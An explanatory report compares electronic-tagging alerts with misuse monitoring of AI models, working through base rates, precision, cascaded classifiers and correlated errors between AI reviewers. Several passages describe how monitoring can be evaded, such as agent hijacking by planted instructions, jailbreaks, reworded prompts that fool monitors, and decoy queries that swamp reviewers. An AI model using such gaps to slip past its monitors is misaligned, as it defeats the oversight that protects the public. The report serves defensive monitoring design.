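# Low-value alerts in electronic tagging and in misuse monitoring of AI models

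## How electronic tagging and AI misuse monitoring produce alerts

Electronic monitoring, or tagging, uses a worn device to track where a person is, or whether they are at home, as a condition of bail, a sentence, release from prison or immigration status. The American criminal justice system began using it in 1983, and the Niskanen Center, a Washington policy institute, estimates that about 250,000 devices are in use there today. England and Wales had 28,700 tagged people in March 2026, according to *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. When a wearer seems to have broken a condition, or the device develops a fault, the system sends an alert, and someone has to decide how to respond.

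Companies that run AI models such as ChatGPT and Claude do similar monitoring. They forbid uses like building weapons or breaking into computer systems, and they scan sessions for signs of these uses. A session is one conversation or one run of an AI agent, a model that works through a task using tools such as email and a web browser. A flag is a mark that the scan places on a session or account for possible misuse.

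Electronic tagging and AI misuse monitoring are worth comparing because they work in similar ways. In both, a machine uses few resources to make a first judgement about everybody, a small staff with limited time checks some of the results, and the events that matter most are rare. Tagging also has a much longer record, which outside auditors have examined. But the comparison is only an analogy. The National Audit Office does not compare tagging with AI, and Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi do not compare misuse monitoring with tagging in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), their paper on how to test misuse monitors.

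### Tags, curfews and zones

The simpler kind of tag uses short-range radio contact between a bracelet on the wearer's ankle and a hub plugged in at home. The supervising agency enters the curfew hours, when the wearer must be indoors. If contact drops during those hours, the equipment sends an alert over the mobile phone network. The hub contains a motion sensor, so the wearer cannot carry it along without being detected. A radio tag shows only whether the wearer is near the hub, not where they go when they are away from it.

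GPS tags locate the wearer by satellite, and newer ones also use phone masts and Wi-Fi, which allows rules about places as well as hours. An inclusion zone is an area where the wearer has to be at set times, usually a circle around a home or workplace. An exclusion zone is an area the wearer must stay out of, such as a victim's street. The Niskanen Center notes that if an inclusion zone has a radius of only 50 feet, minor GPS error can set off repeated alerts about someone who has not left.

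A schedule combines hours and zones. U.S. Courts' *Location Monitoring*, which describes the American federal programme, lists work, school, treatment, church and meetings with a lawyer as typical reasons for approved absence. The programme's officers must respond at any hour to alerts that someone has left early, returned late, failed to return, or gone into or near a forbidden area.

Writers on tagging also distinguish active from passive monitoring, but they define the terms differently. *Electronic monitoring*, by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, applies them to the device. An active tag transmits locations at set intervals, and a passive one stores them for later download. The Niskanen Center applies them to the response, so active monitoring means somebody acts at once and passive monitoring means the supervisor finds out later. Monitoring can be active in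 the first sense but passive in the second, as when a tag reports every minute to an office that is closed overnight.

### One late return

A man in England with a 7 pm curfew might get home at 7.25 because his bus broke down. At 7 pm the hub in his home would not detect his tag, and an alert would go to a 24-hour monitoring centre. Serco, the private contractor that fits tags and monitors the people wearing them, runs the centre, and its staff must review every alert. They may close this one or treat it as a potential breach.

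If they treat it as a breach, Serco must meet contractual deadlines, which the National Audit Office sets out. Serco counts breaches in periods that run from 7 am to 6.59 the next morning. It must notify officials by 10 am on Tuesday and send a "breach pack", the documents and evidence for a decision, by noon on Wednesday. That is 41 hours after the man missed his curfew. The limit ranges from 29 to 53 hours, depending on the time of the breach. In practice Serco was faster, averaging 20 hours in February 2026. Under the contract, Serco must respond faster for a very small group of high-risk wearers.

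If he is on bail awaiting trial, the pack goes to the police, who assess it, decide on a response and report the decision back to Serco. A court may then leave his bail as it was, change the conditions, or send him to custody. If he has recently left prison, the pack goes to a probation officer, who can talk to him, adjust the conditions, issue a formal warning or start a recall to prison. EFF, which opposes tagging, uses almost the same case, a late bus, as its example of how someone can end up back in prison. It does not say how often that happens, and nobody could say for England and Wales, because the number of breaches that lead to enforcement there is unknown.

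American agencies differ in who receives alerts first. In some places, every alert goes straight to the supervising officer. In others, a call centre or contractor triages the alerts, sorting them by urgency and passing on only those that seem to need an officer. Neither arrangement could have stopped the man from being late, and he was probably indoors before anybody looked at his alert.

### One AI session

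A biology student might ask ChatGPT for help with a respiratory virus experiment that keeps failing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of the company's models, describes two checks on such requests. First, a classifier, a small and fast model that sorts text into categories, checks only whether the topic concerns biological and chemical danger or cybersecurity. This request does, so the exchange goes to a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner. The second model places the reply in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it counts as high risk. OpenAI gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the help it restricts, so the student may well get no answer. Vetted research organisations can apply for looser limits.

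Using two models saves computing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on monitoring Google's models, traces the idea to object-detection software from 2001, in which a simple first layer threw out nearly all the irrelevant material and left the heavier computation for doubtful cases. The final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which relies on probes (very small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), added less than a fortieth as much computing as an earlier classifier that judged whole exchanges. However, the second model never checks anything the first fails to flag.

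OpenAI makes any judgement about the student at the level of the account, not from a blocked reply alone. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to a deeper automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI can then add monitoring, switch the account to stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access, cut off some capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

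Human reviewers play a larger part when the concern is violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff look at a flagged account or conversation in context, including the surrounding messages and earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, pass it on for closer review, or find a violation that leads to a ban, which the user can appeal. Abuse detection generally follows this order. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) divides the work into four stages: preparing labelled examples, detection and triage, review and appeals, and auditing the whole system.

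### Blocking during a session, reviewing afterwards

Unlike a monitor that runs afterwards, one that blocks answers has to work while the user waits and can use only what has happened so far. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes both kinds. Real-time classifiers read inputs and outputs and stop dangerous answers, while "offline" monitoring can outperform them because it has more time and computing power. Anthropic wants offline monitoring mainly to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards.

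Later review can also cover several conversations together. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes condensing individual interactions into summaries and analysing the summaries together, which can expose an automated influence campaign whose separate messages all look innocent. According to the same document, when a classifier detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply, a milder step than blocking.

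Later review cannot undo what an agent has done. Pramod and colleagues work through an example in which an AI agent drafts a fraudulent email to harvest passwords at message 14 of a session, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 identifies the right session, but only after the data has been sent. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the session without evidence, since nothing harmful has happened yet. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal.

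When AI misuse monitoring wrongly blocks a response, the user immediately goes without an answer. A wrong flag for later review takes up some of a reviewer's time, and affects the user only if the reviewer also makes a mistake or software acts on the account without a review. Electronic tagging can produce only wrong flags, because a tag can report a departure but cannot prevent it.

### Four events behind one alert

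Alerts with different causes can look much the same, and some go off when nothing has happened. GPS signals are unreliable near tall buildings and underground, so a wearer who has just walked into the workplace where they are supposed to be can appear to be five blocks away. When the Niskanen Center informally tested several tagging systems, alerts repeatedly went off while the person wearing the anklet was asleep in bed. The AI equivalent is a classifier error, such as flagging a novelist's murder scene as a real plan.

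Sometimes the departure is real but harmless. The man on the broken-down bus was late, and the student did ask about a virus. The equipment worked in both cases, so a better sensor would not have helped. Some cases are less clear. EFF reports that call-centre staff often fail to record movements that a wearer arranged in advance, so the system has the right location but the wrong schedule. In this report, a low-value alert is one that needs no action, either because it resulted from an error or because the departure was harmless.

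Unlike an alert, a rule violation takes judgement to establish. A radio tag produces the same record for a man stuck on a bus as for a man who stayed in the pub. An official has to find out what happened and whether it matters, and until then the National Audit Office calls the breach "potential". In AI misuse monitoring, a user who runs a spam campaign has clearly broken the provider's rules and may be banned.

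People who defend either system mostly have serious harm in mind, but a violation may not involve any. A tag wearer can also cause serious harm without violating his schedule. If he assaults someone at home during curfew hours, he sets off no alert because he is where he should be. OpenAI handles cases with signs of serious real-world harm separately, investigating them more deeply and notifying the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

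How closely an alert relates to actual harm depends on what the rule covers. A schedule rule compares a place and a time with a plan. It is easy to state and fairly easy to check, but lateness is weak evidence of danger. A misuse monitor has no such plan, because users don't declare in advance what they will ask. It has to recognise a kind of harm from the text and the agent's actions, often when neither shows the user's purpose. Pramod and colleagues point out that harmful intentions cannot all be known in advance, so any written list of forbidden things will be incomplete. The contrast is not absolute, since an exclusion zone around a victim's home is a location rule aimed at one particular harm, and OpenAI's first classifier, which identifies topics, is more like a curfew.

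### Counting right and wrong flags

Four measures describe how well a monitor performs. Suppose a company checks 1,000 sessions, of which 20 involve misuse. Real misuse is much rarer.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 64 | 936 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are misuse, 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Recall is the share of misuse that the monitor flags, 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, 15 out of 64, or about 23%. More than three in four flags are therefore wrong even though the false-positive rate is 5%, because that rate is a share of harmless sessions, not of flags.

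The monitors that Pramod and colleagues test give each step a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the operator chooses the score that triggers a flag. Lowering this threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, because it catches more misuse but also flags more harmless sessions, so the choice depends on how many false flags the reviewers can review. The paper reports recall with the false-positive rate held below 10%. It omits F1, a common score that combines precision and recall, because F1 varies with the base rate and misuse is far more common in a test set than in real traffic. In live monitoring, a company can estimate precision by checking its flags, but recall is harder to estimate because missed sessions are unmarked, like the five in the table that are mixed in with 931 harmless ones.

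The same calculation works for tags once someone has decided what the alerts should detect. If the target is any departure from the schedule, the alert about the late bus was correct and raises the system's precision, but it was a false positive if the target is people who are about to commit a crime.

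## Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

In the table above, one session in 50 is misuse. Suppose instead that one in 100,000 is, and that the monitor still has 75% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. Precision then falls from 23% to 0.015%, or one correct flag in about 6,700, because there are far more harmless sessions for the monitor to flag wrongly for every case of misuse.

### Precision from Bayes' rule

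Bayes' rule converts recall, the probability of a flag given misuse, into precision, the probability of misuse given a flag. A session picked at random is misuse and gets a flag with probability base rate × recall. It is harmless and gets a flag with probability (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate. Every flag comes from one of these two groups, so:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

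With the table's figures, that is 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.049), or 23%.

Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones, rather than by all flags, gives the odds that a flag is right, and the formula becomes simpler:

odds that a flag is right = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [recall ÷ false-positive rate]

The left-hand bracket is the prior odds, which depend on the traffic, and the right-hand bracket is the likelihood ratio, which depends on the monitor. In the table the prior odds are 1 to 49 and the likelihood ratio is 15, so the odds that a flag is right are 15 to 49. For half the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio has to equal the number of harmless sessions per misuse session, which is 49 in the table and 99,999 when one session in 100,000 is misuse.

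For a given rate of misuse, the share of flags that are correct depends on the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of AI tools that look for false citations in research papers, estimates that if 2% of citations were false, about 24 of every 25 flags from the model GPT-5.1 would be mistaken. Some models that caught at least 89% of the false citations would have an even larger share of mistaken flags, because they also flagged more of the genuine ones.

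A detector can score well in tests and still raise mostly false alerts when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors of AI agents that have started following an attacker's planted instructions. Tests of these detectors often report the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked session above a random harmless one, a score that does not depend on the base rate. One detector scored 0.879, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet it would raise 12 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions were attacks. The likelihood ratio also depends partly on the sessions being monitored. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, precision moved between 4% and 12%.

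Some newer tests state precision at an assumed base rate, including *PreAct-Bench* (2026) for monitors of language models and *SITO* (2026) for a commercial service that screens text for harm. *SITO* assumes base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, which may suit a forum moderator but are probably much too high for someone looking for weapons builders among all the users of a chatbot.

### An illustrative day

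Suppose a hypothetical AI provider handles 100 million sessions a day, of which one in 100,000 is misuse. Its monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, so each day it flags 900 of the 1,000 misuse sessions and 999,990 of the 99,999,000 harmless ones. Only 900 of the 1,000,890 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.09%. If each flag takes two minutes to read, the provider would need about 4,170 people working eight-hour shifts every day to read them all.

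Better recall would hardly improve precision. Catching every case would add 100 correct flags and raise precision to 0.1%. To reach 50% precision with recall still at 90%, the provider would have to cut false flags to 900 a day. That would require a false-positive rate of about nine in a million, some 1,100 times lower than before.

It would also struggle to show that its false-flag rate was that low. Suppose it runs the monitor on 100,000 sessions known to be harmless and sees no false flags. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the actual false-flag rate could still be as high as 30 in a million, which would mean 3,000 false flags a day and a precision of 23%.

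The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the number a provider knows least about. If misuse were one session in 1,000, only 8% of the original monitor's flags would be correct. This sensitivity is one reason to screen by topic first, as OpenAI does. Misuse is presumably more common among conversations about viruses than among all conversations, so the later check has a higher base rate to work with.

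### Axelsson on intrusion detection

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection systems, which scan a network's logs for signs of a break-in. In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* calculated how accurate these systems would have to be. The fallacy is to ignore how common a condition is when judging a test result. Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

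He then imagined a small office network with a few dozen users, which produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 20 of the million records contain signs of an intrusion. Even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. With the same false-alarm rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms would be right. The detection rate makes little difference, and Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor is the ability to suppress false alarms.

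The network in Axelsson's example has one security officer, who could in principle investigate 100 false alarms a day. But then only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the officer to stop caring about them, even with enough time to investigate each one. He mentions old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms.

The claim that false alarms make people lose faith in a device has weaker support than the arithmetic. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, so he relied on research about people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. That may also be true of people who review AI sessions, but they are there to read flags, whereas a ship's engineer has other things to do when an alarm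 goes off.

Axelsson compared his target with published test results. Systems that flagged unusual activity had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. The best of those that matched known attack patterns came close to the target, but their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks, and the tests used simulated traffic. He added that nobody had shown the target to be impossible to meet.

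### Unusual is not the same as harmful

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why systems that look for unusual activity had a poor record. Machine learning already worked well for recommending products and filtering spam, yet few organisations relied on it to find intrusions. They argued that finding intrusions is a different kind of task. A spam filter learns from examples of both spam and ordinary mail, and matches new messages to one or the other. An anomaly detector learns only what normal traffic looks like, so its users have to assume that everything else is an attack. Abbasi and colleagues cite the paper for this point, writing that intrusion detection breaks the "closed-world" assumption behind most machine learning.

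The assumption fails because harmless traffic is so varied that it constantly includes new and unusual activity. Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap", in which an analyst learns that a connection is unusual but gets little help from the detector in working out what it means. Mistakes also do more harm here than in book recommendation, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time.

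The odds formula shows why a better detector would not solve this problem. Suppose 90% of misuse sessions and 2% of harmless ones are unusual. A detector that measured unusualness perfectly would have a likelihood ratio of 45 (90 / 2), and better engineering could not raise it, because those harmless sessions really are unusual. Tagging has the same limit, as in the example of the man on the late bus.

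Sommer and Paxson's argument applies only partly to AI misuse monitoring. Most of the classifiers that AI companies describe learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, so they are more like spam filters than anomaly detectors. The argument applies more fully to new kinds of misuse, for which nobody has examples yet.

### When a doubtful flag is worth acting on

Low precision does not by itself mean that a company should ignore its flags. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that it can be right to treat a case as bad when it is probably fine, if the two possible mistakes have very different costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to act whenever the probability of misuse exceeds

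cost of a wrong flag ÷ (cost of a wrong flag + cost of a miss)

In Elkan's example, a bank must approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank $20 in annoyance, while refusing a thief is worth $20. Approving an honest payment earns the bank 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent payment loses all of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4%, even though about 24 of 25 customers at that level of risk would be honest.

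Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, apply the same reasoning to network security. They assume that missing an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, and take their base rate from a test with 43 attacks in 660,000 sessions. The best setting for their example detector catches 72% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 15 in 100,000. About three in four alarms are false at that setting, but the administrator should still respond to every alarm.

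Their method also shows when the detector is no use. If attacks are rarer than about one session in 15 million, the administrator should ignore the alarms. If more than 0.7% of sessions are attacks, it is better to treat every session as an attack. Between those rates, the detector should be more sensitive the more common attacks are.

The provider with 100 million sessions has about 1,111 false flags for every correct one, so checking every flag is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 1,111 times as bad as a needless check. At Ulvila and Gaffney's ratio of 500, checking every flag would not be worthwhile, but the provider could still check the flags with the highest scores, which are more likely to be right than the average flag. About one unflagged session in 990,000 is misuse, so the provider should check every session, flagged or not, if a miss is more than 990,000 times as bad as a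 needless check.

The harm from each kind of error is hard to estimate. Missed misuse might lead to some spam or to an epidemic, so one threshold for all misuse makes little sense. Ulvila and Gaffney also count the harm that alarms do to users, in their case slower computers while someone investigates. A company that counts only its reviewers' wages as the cost of an alarm will set its threshold too low.

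### Reviewing only the most suspicious cases

A company can decide how much it is able to review and start with the most suspicious cases, instead of choosing a threshold. In December 2023, users of an AI safety forum discussed how well this would work. *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* (2023), the post by Aidan O'Gara that began the discussion, argued for more research on making AI systems hard to trick. A long reply, later published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research as *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, argued that companies could manage misuse without much progress in that research. Several AI monitors would score every query, and human experts would read the most suspicious 0.01% to 1%. Redwood Research intended the larger shares for a separate biology service with identity checks and higher prices, and 0.01% for catching hacking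 on a company's main service.

O'Gara calculated the cost of having people read every query. If a subscriber sends 300 queries a month and each takes 15 seconds to read, a reviewer would spend 75 minutes on them. Even at $5 an hour, that would cost $6.25 out of a $20 subscription. Reading 0.1% of the queries would cost less than a cent.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies how to choose AI answers for review, points out that when review capacity is fixed, only the order of the scores matters. If an update raised all of a monitor's scores without changing their order, reviewers using a fixed threshold would get more flags than they could handle, but those reviewing the top 0.1% would still see the same cases.

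Workload is also easier to plan. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates fraud teams whose software sends doubtful payments to human reviewers. On one dataset, reviewers had to check 46% of payments on average, but all of them in at least one period in 20. A team staffed for the average would have been overwhelmed during those periods.

The drawback of flagging a fixed share of sessions is that the cut-off depends on the number of reviewers, not on the level of danger. If misuse tripled in a week, a fixed threshold would produce about three times as many correct flags, whereas a fixed share would leave some of the new cases unread. In a quiet week, reviewers would read harmless sessions just to fill the quota. An attacker could also send many suspicious-looking decoys to push the real request down the list.

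Flagging a fixed share of sessions also limits precision. The top 1% of 100 million sessions is a million sessions, and only 1,000 sessions in the example are misuse, so precision cannot exceed 0.1% even if the ranking is perfect. For the top 0.01%, the limit is 10%. Redwood Research also suggests reading some queries at random to catch misuse that all the monitors miss. But if one session in 100,000 is misuse, a random sample of 10,000 sessions would probably contain none.

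### How flags build up on an account

The calculations so far are per session, but companies usually suspend whole accounts. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, and its errors are independent. The chance that a harmless user gets through 1,000 sessions without a flag is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so about 63% of such users get at least one flag. Someone who starts 20 sessions a day would reach 1,000 in under two months.

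The errors are unlikely to be independent, because people tend to ask about the same things repeatedly. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 2% of the sessions of one user in 20, perhaps crime novelists and toxicologists, and never flags anyone else. The average false-flag rate is still 0.1%, but each of those users gets about 20 flags. Fewer people are affected, but a novelist with 20 flags looks much more like a criminal than someone with one flag does.

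Repetition also helps to catch misuse, and Redwood Research's proposal depends on this. It assumes that someone would need at least 100 queries to get serious help with a biological weapon. If reviewers read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and each dangerous query has only a 5% chance of being among them, they have a 99.4% chance of catching the person before the hundredth query. One confirmed query would lead to a ban and a report to the FBI. The 5% figure is recall, though O'Gara called it "precision" in the discussion. If 1,000 of 100 million daily queries were dangerous, reviewers would read 100,000 queries and find 50 dangerous ones, a precision of 0.05%.

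The 99.4% figure also assumes that each attempt is caught or missed independently of the others. An attacker who finds wording that fools the monitors once can probably use it 100 times, so Redwood Research wants a mix of monitors and bans quick enough to prevent trial and error. If 200 attackers each have a 0.6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. To deal with many attackers, Redwood proposes shutting down the service or making the monitoring much more reliable once more than three FBI investigations are open.

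A company could also wait for several flags before it acts. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is too costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring signals makes the system useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise. If a company instead counts flags and acts only at the third, the share of harmless users affected over 1,000 sessions falls from 63% to 8%, and it would still catch 88% of people who send 100 dangerous queries with a 5% chance of a flag each. But if one account in 100,000 belonged to such a person, about 9,000 harmless accounts would still reach three flags for each dangerous one that did. Waiting for the third flag would also make very little difference to the novelist with 20 flags.

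### A second review

AI companies commonly check flags again before acting on them. Suppose the provider in the example adds a second review that keeps 90% of the correct flags. The share of remaining flags that are correct then depends on how many false flags the review lets through.

| | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Precision | Staff to read them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 900 | 999,990 | 0.09% | 4,170 |
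| Second review passes 1% of false flags | 810 | 10,000 | 7.5% | 45 |
| Second review passes 20% of false flags | 810 | 200,000 | 0.4% | 840 |

If the second review wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's, precision rises to 7.5% and recall drops from 90% to 81%. Ulvila and Gaffney found that with two identical intrusion detectors, responding only when both raise an alarm is best only if attacks are rarer than about one session in 400,000. At the higher base rate of their test, the administrator should respond to an alarm from either one, which catches more attacks but also brings more false alarms. Their detectors gave far fewer false alarms than the provider's monitor does, so confirmation helped less. Their formulas also assume that the two checks make independent mistakes.

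The harmless sessions that reach the second review are the ones the first monitor wrongly flagged, such as a thriller about nerve gas or homework for a computer security course, and another model may well make the same mistake. If the second review also flags 20% of them, precision is only 0.4%. For two checks that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless sessions, this takes a correlation of only 0.19 between their errors (0 means independent and 1 means identical).

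### Does cheap machine review solve the problem?

The best objection to this argument is that it assumes reading flags is expensive. If a model can review a flag for one cent, reviewing a million flags a day would cost $10,000, which is little for a company with 100 million daily sessions. The company could then add a third review like the second. If all three stages made independent mistakes, 729 correct flags and about 100 false ones would remain, a precision of 88%, and a few people could read them. On this view, rare misuse need not be a problem for an AI company, as it was for Axelsson's lone security officer.

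The objection is right about the cost of reading, but more reviews raise precision less when AI reviewers share their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten AI judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two answers. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so all ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were right over 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if each judge is wrong 8% of the time, a second judge repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes. More than half of the false flags in the example would then get through.

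These judges compared answers rather than looking for misuse, so the numbers may not apply to misuse monitoring, but other studies support the general pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that more accurate models share more of their errors. It reports that models from the same developer are especially alike. Hossain and colleagues, however, found leading models about as similar across companies as within one, so buying the second reviewer from a competitor may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested cheaper, specialised judges and found that language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. Combining the two kinds in stages brought only small gains.

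Shared errors also hide missed cases. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when two AI overseers both accept something, nobody can tell from their agreement whether both are right or both are wrong.

One way to make reviewers less alike is to mix leading models with small open ones. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of the two groups, though adding the weaker judges did not beat the best group of three on accuracy. Giving the second reviewer different information probably helps more. For example, the second model could see the novelist's account history, with its 40 earlier chapters, instead of only the murder scene that the first monitor read.

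Under proposals like Redwood Research's, human reviewers still decide on bans and reports to the FBI. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag reads 240 in an eight-hour shift. About 18 of those would be real at a precision of 7.5%, but only about one at 0.4%, and the reviewer would have to notice it among 239 harmless sessions that two machines had already marked as suspicious. This is much closer to the situation of Axelsson's officer, and cheaper machine review improves it only by removing the false flags.

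A company could let software act on the flags without human review. In the example, if 20% of the false flags got through the second review, software that acted on every remaining flag would penalise 200,000 harmless sessions a day. Cheaper machine review does not reduce the harm to a researcher who loses an account in the middle of a project. How much a wrong flag matters depends on the response. One that only triggers another automatic check costs a cent, so a company can set a very low threshold for that check. Suspending an account harms the user far more, so under Elkan's rule it requires a much higher probability of misuse.

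## Schedule rules and the need to ask permission

The number of low-value alerts from a tag depends partly on the rules the wearer must follow. If a court only bans the wearer from going near a victim's house, an ordinary week should set off no alerts. If every trip needs an approved time, a late bus or an extra shift causes a schedule deviation, and the wearer has to get permission beforehand or risk an alert.

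### Rules for young people in California

*Electronic Monitoring of Youth in the California Juvenile Justice System* (2017) was the first survey of these rules across a whole American state. Coen, Tung and colleagues at UC Berkeley's Samuelson Clinic conducted it with the East Bay Community Law Center, which defends young people in court. They asked all 58 California counties for their rules, and every county replied. Seven had no programme, and 48 of the other 51 sent the conditions that young people on tags had to follow.

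At least 43 counties confined young people to their homes except for school, work, court, religious services and other approved activities. Many also required notice of any schedule change, but the amount of notice varied widely.

| Notice required for a change | Number of counties |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | At least 15 |
| 48 hours | At least 7 |
| 72 hours | At least 1 |
| By the Wednesday before | At least 1 |
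| A full week | At least 4 |

A teenager who hears on Monday about a rehearsal on Thursday could ask permission in time under a 48-hour notice rule, but not under a one-week rule. Coen and colleagues expected long notice periods to be hardest on low-income families, because about 40% of American hourly workers learn their shifts a week or less ahead. A parent with such a job may not know in time who can drive a child to an appointment. At least five counties also required a parent or guardian to be present whenever the young person was at home. Mariposa County required written permission to change the means of transport.

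The number of rules is a poor guide to how strict they are. Lassen County had 56 rules, written at a college reading level, while Solano County had eight. But Solano's first rule alone confined young people to their homes and made them ask by Wednesday for any schedule change the following week.

In at least four counties, a lost signal or a tamper signal counted as "prima facie" evidence, enough to establish a violation unless the young person could rebut it. A teenager therefore had to disprove a false alert. Three of those counties also required a week's notice.

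Santa Barbara County put some young people on home detention, but it used GPS to keep others out of an exclusion zone and otherwise let them go where they liked. This looser option protects only the places somebody thought to include in the zone.

### How counties enforce the rules

A study of written rules cannot show how strictly officers apply them. A county with eight rules might detain someone for a first breach that a county with 56 rules would overlook. Some documents did cover enforcement. Glenn County had a grid of responses ranging from counselling or writing an essay to arrest, and told officers to use the mildest response that would work. Other counties gave officers little or no guidance.

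Coen and colleagues tried to find out which violations were most common in Alameda County and which led to the harshest punishments. The county did not always keep that information, and much of what it had was in individual case files. But one county document reported that from July 2012 to June 2013, officers booked 120 young people into custody for GPS failures and 24 for failures on home supervision. Without the number of young people in each group, those figures cannot show which group was more likely to end up in custody.

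The documents had other weaknesses as evidence. Most dated from spring 2016 or earlier, and some counties sent several versions without identifying the current one. It was also hard to separate the burden of the tag from that of probation, since some judges order home detention without a tag. The project began with complaints from defence lawyers, and its report concentrates on rules that look burdensome.

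### GPS as a way to enforce house arrest

Most California counties have GPS tags that could support looser rules like Santa Barbara's, but few use them that way. Crump (2019), in *Tracking the Trackers*, drew on hundreds of public-records requests to the state's probation departments and found that they had mostly used GPS to enforce house arrest. In a follow-up, Crump and Gandhi (2020) counted 44 counties with GPS tags for young people. Thirty-six used them only for house arrest, which a radio tag can also enforce. Seven also used wider zones, and one very small county had no clear policy.

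Written rules can differ from practice. In the 2017 survey, 12 counties besides Santa Barbara mentioned inclusion or exclusion zones in their documents, but only two of them, San Francisco and Sonoma, were among the seven that Crump and Gandhi found using GPS flexibly.

Crump argues that many young people already found house arrest too hard to follow consistently, and that a tag makes this worse because it detects every violation, however minor. This is an overstatement, since a tag cannot detect a forbidden visitor, but it does detect nearly every absence from home at the wrong time. An officer who relies on phone calls and visits will miss most of the short ones. Crump recommends that probation departments write guidelines to distinguish serious violations from trivial ones and respond accordingly, which would reduce punishments but not alerts.

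Evidence from adults conflicts on whether closer monitoring makes people more likely to fail. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Assessment of Electronic Monitoring* (Bales, Mann and colleagues, 2010) compared 5,034 medium- and high-risk people on tags in Florida with about 267,000 others under supervision, using statistical matching to make the groups similar. Those on tags had a 31% lower risk of absconding or having their supervision revoked. But a study in Santa Clara County, California, found that people on tags before trial were more than three times as likely as others awaiting trial to have their release revoked for breaking its conditions. Smith and Robson (2022) cite it in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, their study of tagging in San Francisco.

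The difference may arise because people on probation in Florida already had many conditions to break, with or without a tag, whereas people awaiting trial may take on most of their conditions along with the tag. The Florida result is for tagging as a whole, so it cannot show whether requiring a week's notice works better than requiring 24 hours' notice.

### Permission for adults

Adults face similar rules. In the federal Western District of Washington, wearers must request any trip at least two business days ahead and give the date, times, address and reason, according to U.S. Courts' *FAQs*. Someone who learns on Friday afternoon of an appointment on Monday is therefore too late to request it. The district allows 50 hours of work a week plus ten for commuting, and one religious service of up to five hours including travel. The officer decides whether to allow more. Wearers can go to the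 nearest emergency room without approval but must provide proof of the visit afterwards.

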